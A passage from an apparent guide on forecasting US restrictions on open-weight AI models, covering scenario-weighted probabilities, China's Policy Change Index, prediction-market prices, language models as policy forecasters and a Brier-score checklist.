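The two kinds of rule together make up 0.039 of a total of 0.391, so the forecast is 10 percent. A forecaster who treated the promise as covering both routes would have forecast 3.3 percent, and would score badly if the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one Anthropic received.

### Forecasting through a shock

Many endorsements would hold in a quiet year but fail after an attack. A single probability hides this, so it helps to split the forecast by whether a serious misuse incident happens and, if one does, whose model was involved. A serious incident here is one in which an attacker does major damage and investigators publicly name an open-weight model.

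| What happens by the end of 2027 | Chance | Chance of a rule in that case | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious incident | 75% | 6% | 4.5 points |
| Incident with a Chinese open model | 15% | 20% | 3 points |
| Incident with an American open model | 10% | 45% | 4.5 points |
| Total | 100% | | 12 points |

Nearly two thirds of the risk comes from incidents that probably won't happen. A forecaster who thinks an incident is twice as likely, with the same split between Chinese and American models, should estimate 18 percent. None of the speeches in the table would justify a change that large.

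The split also shows how much an endorsement should change the forecast. The testimony to the Senate committee was given a ratio of 0.5, and in a quiet year it might halve the odds. After an attack, the official would say that circumstances had changed, so the ratio might be 0.9. Applying each ratio to its own row gives 9.3 percent overall, compared with 6.4 percent when 0.5 is applied to every row. The difference would shrink if the official had told the senators that the endorsement would still hold after an attack.

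If an incident does happen, the forecaster restarts from that row. New statements then count for more, because officials risk more by repeating a promise. Suppose the White House reaffirms its support a month after an attack that used an American model, and the probability of it doing so was 0.5 if a rule is coming and 0.8 if it isn't. The reaffirmation lowers the probability of a rule from 45 percent to 34, a much bigger change than the same words would have caused the month before.

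The 45 percent should fall as 2027 goes on, because officials would have less time to respond to an incident. After one in January they would have time for an interim rule and perhaps a statute, but after one in November they could manage only a letter or a hurried rule.

### How an endorsement ages

The committee testimony lowered the forecast from 12 to 6.4 percent on the assumption that it still described the office's policy. A year later that may not be true. A simple correction is to estimate the chance that the statement still applies and use it to weight the two forecasts. With a 70 percent chance, the forecast is 0.7 × 6.4 + 0.3 × 12, or 8.1 percent. If the official resigns and the chance drops to 40 percent, the forecast rises to 9.8 percent.

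This gradually returns the forecast to where it would have been without the statement. It assumes that the successor is an ordinary official. If the president replaces a supporter of open weights with someone who has called for licensing, the forecast should go above 12. A promise in a statute doesn't need this correction, because it binds the successor too. Neither does vague praise, which was worth about one point to begin with.

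The right rate of decay depends on the subject. For open weights, it seems sensible to review the 70 percent after every major open release and every resignation.

### Reading the People's Daily by machine

The ratios so far are guesses. Chinese official language is the one case where researchers have tried to measure, over decades, whether changes in words come before changes in policy. Chan and Zhong (2018), in *Reading China*, built the Policy Change Index from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper. They assumed that the Party uses the paper to prepare the public for new policies, so a shift in what its editors treat as important should come before a policy change.

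For each quarter, they trained a neural network on the previous five years of articles to guess, from an article's text and a few facts such as its length, whether it had appeared on the front page. They held back a fifth of the articles to test the network, then ran it on the next quarter's articles. The index is the absolute difference between the two scores. If the network scored 0.72 on the held-back articles and 0.55 on the new quarter (invented figures), the index would be 0.17, which suggests that the editors had changed their minds about what belonged on the front page. The full data set has 1.9 million articles, about 12 percent of them from the front page.

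A spike indicates a change in policy but doesn't identify it, so Chan and Zhong read samples of the articles that the network misclassified. Those from early 2004 included many front-page stories about rural support and the social safety net, which the network had predicted would be on inside pages. In *The “Value” of Propaganda*, they write that this signal came five quarters before Hu Jintao's "Harmonious Society" programme slowed market reform in 2005.

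The index also moved months ahead of the Great Leap Forward in 1958, the start of economic reform in 1978 and its acceleration in 1993. It gave no advance warning of the Cultural Revolution in 1966 or the stimulus package of 2008, and it did not detect the suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989. Chan and Zhong explain these failures well. Mao planned the Cultural Revolution in secret, the stimulus responded to a financial crisis from abroad, and the newspaper hardly mentioned the Tiananmen suppression. They also say that the index has raised no major false alarms.

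That record is weaker than it looks. Chan and Zhong tested the index mostly on events they already knew about, and they chose the five-year window after trying others, although a ten-year window gave a similar result. The network also used word meanings learned from the newspaper's whole run up to 2017, so the version that predicted 1958 had some information from later decades. Outsiders can run the public code, but they need their own copy of the newspaper because Chan and Zhong can't release theirs.

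Live predictions are a fairer test. *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China’s Next Moves*, from the Mercatus Center, where Zhong worked, recounts two successes, though an institution describing its own tool will naturally pick the successes. In spring 2019 the index showed no sign that Beijing was preparing its public for trade concessions, and two weeks later the talks with Washington collapsed. In 2020 it detected unusual emphasis on military power a few months before Chinese jets began crossing the median line of the Taiwan Strait.

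A second index had a more mixed result. Chan and Zhong trained a model on *People's Daily* articles from 1989 to match each day's coverage of the 2019 Hong Kong protests to a date in the lead-up to the Tiananmen crackdown. The coverage on August 5, 2019 resembled that of May 26, 1989, nine days before the crackdown. No massacre followed, but Beijing imposed a national security law on the city in 2020. Quinn (2020) reports that the researchers had detected a change in language that April but had not predicted the law. The tone of the coverage was a fair guide to Beijing's intentions, though it gave little indication of how Beijing would carry them out.

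For open weights, the index would probably have been little help in 2026. An entry in an export catalogue is a much smaller policy change than the Great Leap Forward, and officials kept praising open source until the October draft. The 14 weeks of warning came from reporters. A low reading on the index is weak evidence on any narrow question. In the second quarter of 2024, the index was close to its all-time low, according to Policy Change Index's *All the Chinese President's Men*.

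The same newsletter introduced a tool that uses language models to track how the *People's Daily* portrays 28 senior politicians in relation to Xi Jinping. Foreign minister Qin Gang's score began falling in late June 2023, weeks before rumours of his removal spread. The tool could help with the ageing problem, because a forecaster could discount an official's promises early if the score of an official closely tied to open source fell similarly.

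The newer *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) provides something closer to a base rate. It describes a classifier that compares pairs of Chinese policy documents and labels the later one as broadening, narrowing, reversing or continuing the earlier. Applied to AI policy up to 2024, the classifier found 1,147 broadenings and 86 narrowings under Xi, about 13 to 1, along with 18 reversals. Under Hu it found 36 broadenings and 10 narrowings. Changes of direction were much more common in national documents (9.7 percent of pairs) than in provincial ones (1.6 percent), but the provincial rate ranged from 0.5 percent in Jilin to 15.5 percent in Anhui. A forecaster can therefore mostly ignore Jilin's statements about open source, but not Anhui's. These counts cover all AI policy, most of which Beijing had no reason to restrict. They also stop before open Chinese models became the world's best, so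 they probably understate the current risk.

### What markets and tournaments priced

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 17 cents implies a probability of about 17 percent. Tournament sites collect forecasts without bets. Both have hosted questions about AI regulation, and in mid-2026 the question closest to the one here was on Polymarket, a prediction market. Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?* shows it at 17 percent on July 15.

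That contract would pay out if the government took formal action intended to ban the public from getting or using any open model, including a Chinese one. A licence requirement for future American releases might not qualify. Traders had also exchanged only about 262 dollars in total since the market opened, and the gap between the buying and selling prices was 5 cents, so one person with 50 dollars could have moved the price.

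A related contract shows how much the wording matters. Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* put the probability at 44 percent in early July. The contract covered closed models and depended on an action's effect, not its purpose, so a ban on serving foreigners would count if it led the company to withdraw the model for everyone, as happened with Anthropic in June.

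Two other platforms had questions about regulation in general. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* lists a contract on the exchange Kalshi, and Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* is a tournament question.

| Event | Platform | When | Probability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on an open-source model in 2026 | Polymarket | July 15 | 17% | $262 traded |
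| Another major model withdrawn from the public in 2026 | Polymarket | Early July | 44% | $5,500 traded |
| A bill regulating AI becomes law by January 1, 2027 | Kalshi | Early June | 17% | $7,100 traded |
| AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 | Metaculus | July | 21% | 820 forecasters |

The Metaculus forecast has the most contributors and a useful record of what changed their minds. They cited a report that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger a release as a reason to raise the probability, and the watered-down executive order as a reason to lower it. The order that Trump signed in June evidently did not settle the question, though a reader who saw only its title might have expected it to.

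Some question writers have handled this better. A Manifold question reproduced by Mantic asks about new binding government limits on American models, and excludes developers' own geographic restrictions, existing export controls and controls on hardware. Mantic's *Will 3+ prominent US politicians advocate for banning open-weight AI models?* counts only statements that clearly call for a ban and name open models. Questions like the second can supply the denominator of a likelihood ratio, because they record how often politicians call for restrictions that never arrive.

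The wording of a forecasting question can be ambiguous even when traders have bet heavily on it. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that by late 2025 traders had bet more than 59 million dollars on whether Polymarket would launch its own American platform that year. The company then quietly opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as "live". Forecasters would have the same kind of dispute about model weights if officials gradually made a "voluntary" scheme compulsory.

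These prices cannot replace the 12 percent because they cover other events and shorter periods, and the open-source contract had hardly any traders. They do give some reason to doubt a starting point as low as 1 percent or as high as 60 percent.

### Language models as policy forecasters

A forecaster can also ask a language model. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* on 99 AI bills, of which 38 had passed and 61 had failed. They scored predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on passed bills and its accuracy on failed bills. Always guessing "fail" therefore scores only 0.5.

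A model given the text of the bill scored 0.80, while a rule based only on whether the bill was in the US Congress scored 0.86. Adding dated events from before the decision raised the model's score to 0.89, and the whole gain came from the 36 percent of bills that had any such events on record. These results are consistent with the order of work here, which starts from a base rate and then looks for consultations and leaks. A more elaborate setup with several model instances reached 0.96, but its developers had trained the models after 64 percent of the bills were decided, so the training data may have included the results.

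Two of their other experiments give forecasters reason not to have separate instances of a model play the White House, Nvidia and the National Security Agency and argue with one another. When Le and colleagues asked models who would gain and lose from a policy, a single prompt covering all the parties beat separate agents on all three models they tried. The simulated actors were also very suggestible. They adopted a proposed action 5.8 percent of the time without prompting, 35.5 percent after a partner argued for it, and 40.5 percent when it merely appeared in a list of options. A forecaster who offers a simulated official the option of licensing open weights may get a licensing regime simply because it was offered.

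Models can also misjudge how much to change a forecast. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, gave models 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item, and compared each model's change in probability with the change in the human crowd's forecast. The models often moved in the right direction but by much too little, and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Versions trained to reason did better than the models they were built from. The crowd's forecast is only a stand-in for the right answer, and the news item may not have caused it to change.

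These were small open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the main models in the bill experiment dated from 2023 and 2024. Neither study tested the strongest models of December 2026, which are far more capable. It would still be wise for forecasters to ask a current model for its two likelihoods separately and do the multiplication themselves, since that exposes an update that is too small or in the wrong direction.

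### A checklist, and a way to keep score

Before changing a forecast because of an official statement:

1. Reread the resolution criteria and check that the statement covers the same act, the same models and the same country's developers.
2. Ask whether the current forecast already includes this news, or an earlier version of it.
3. Write down the probability of the statement if the restriction is coming, then the probability if it isn't, and only then divide.
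4. Find out who said it, who was listening, and whether that person would have to sign the rule.
5. Estimate the forecast again for a world in which an attack has just happened.
6. Set a date to review the statement, and review it sooner if the speaker leaves or a much stronger open model appears.

The two probabilities in the third step are worth logging, along with the date and the forecast before and after, so that forecasters can score each update when the question resolves. They usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Moving from 12 to 45 percent on the report of consultations improves the score by 0.47 if the rule comes (from 0.774 to 0.303) and worsens it by 0.19 if it doesn't (from 0.014 to 0.203).

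If 45 percent is the right probability, the expected gain is the square of the change in the forecast, 0.33 × 0.33, or about 0.11. The routine speech moved the forecast by just over one point, for an expected gain of 0.00014. Getting one report of consultations right gains as much as getting several hundred such speeches right, so a forecaster with limited time should spend more of it on the reports.

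A forecaster can also use the log to check whether they generally react too much or too little to news. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the sum of the squared moves on a question, including the last jump to 0 or 1, should average p × (1 − p), where p is the first forecast. For a first forecast of 0.12, that is 0.106. Suppose the forecast went from 0.12 to 0.108 after a speech, rose to 0.42 after a report of consultations, and dropped to 0 when no rule came. The total is about 0.27, well over the average, but a single question proves nothing because even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes meet a false alarm. If the totals over thirty questions are about double what the formula gives, the forecaster is probably overreacting to news, and if they are about half, the forecaster is probably underreacting.

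Forecasters can fill the log faster with shorter questions, because a question that closes at the end of 2027 provides only one result in 13 months. Two shorter questions would test the same two columns within weeks: whether the Commerce Department will publish a request for comments on model weights by the end of March, and whether a named official will repeat an endorsement at the next hearing.
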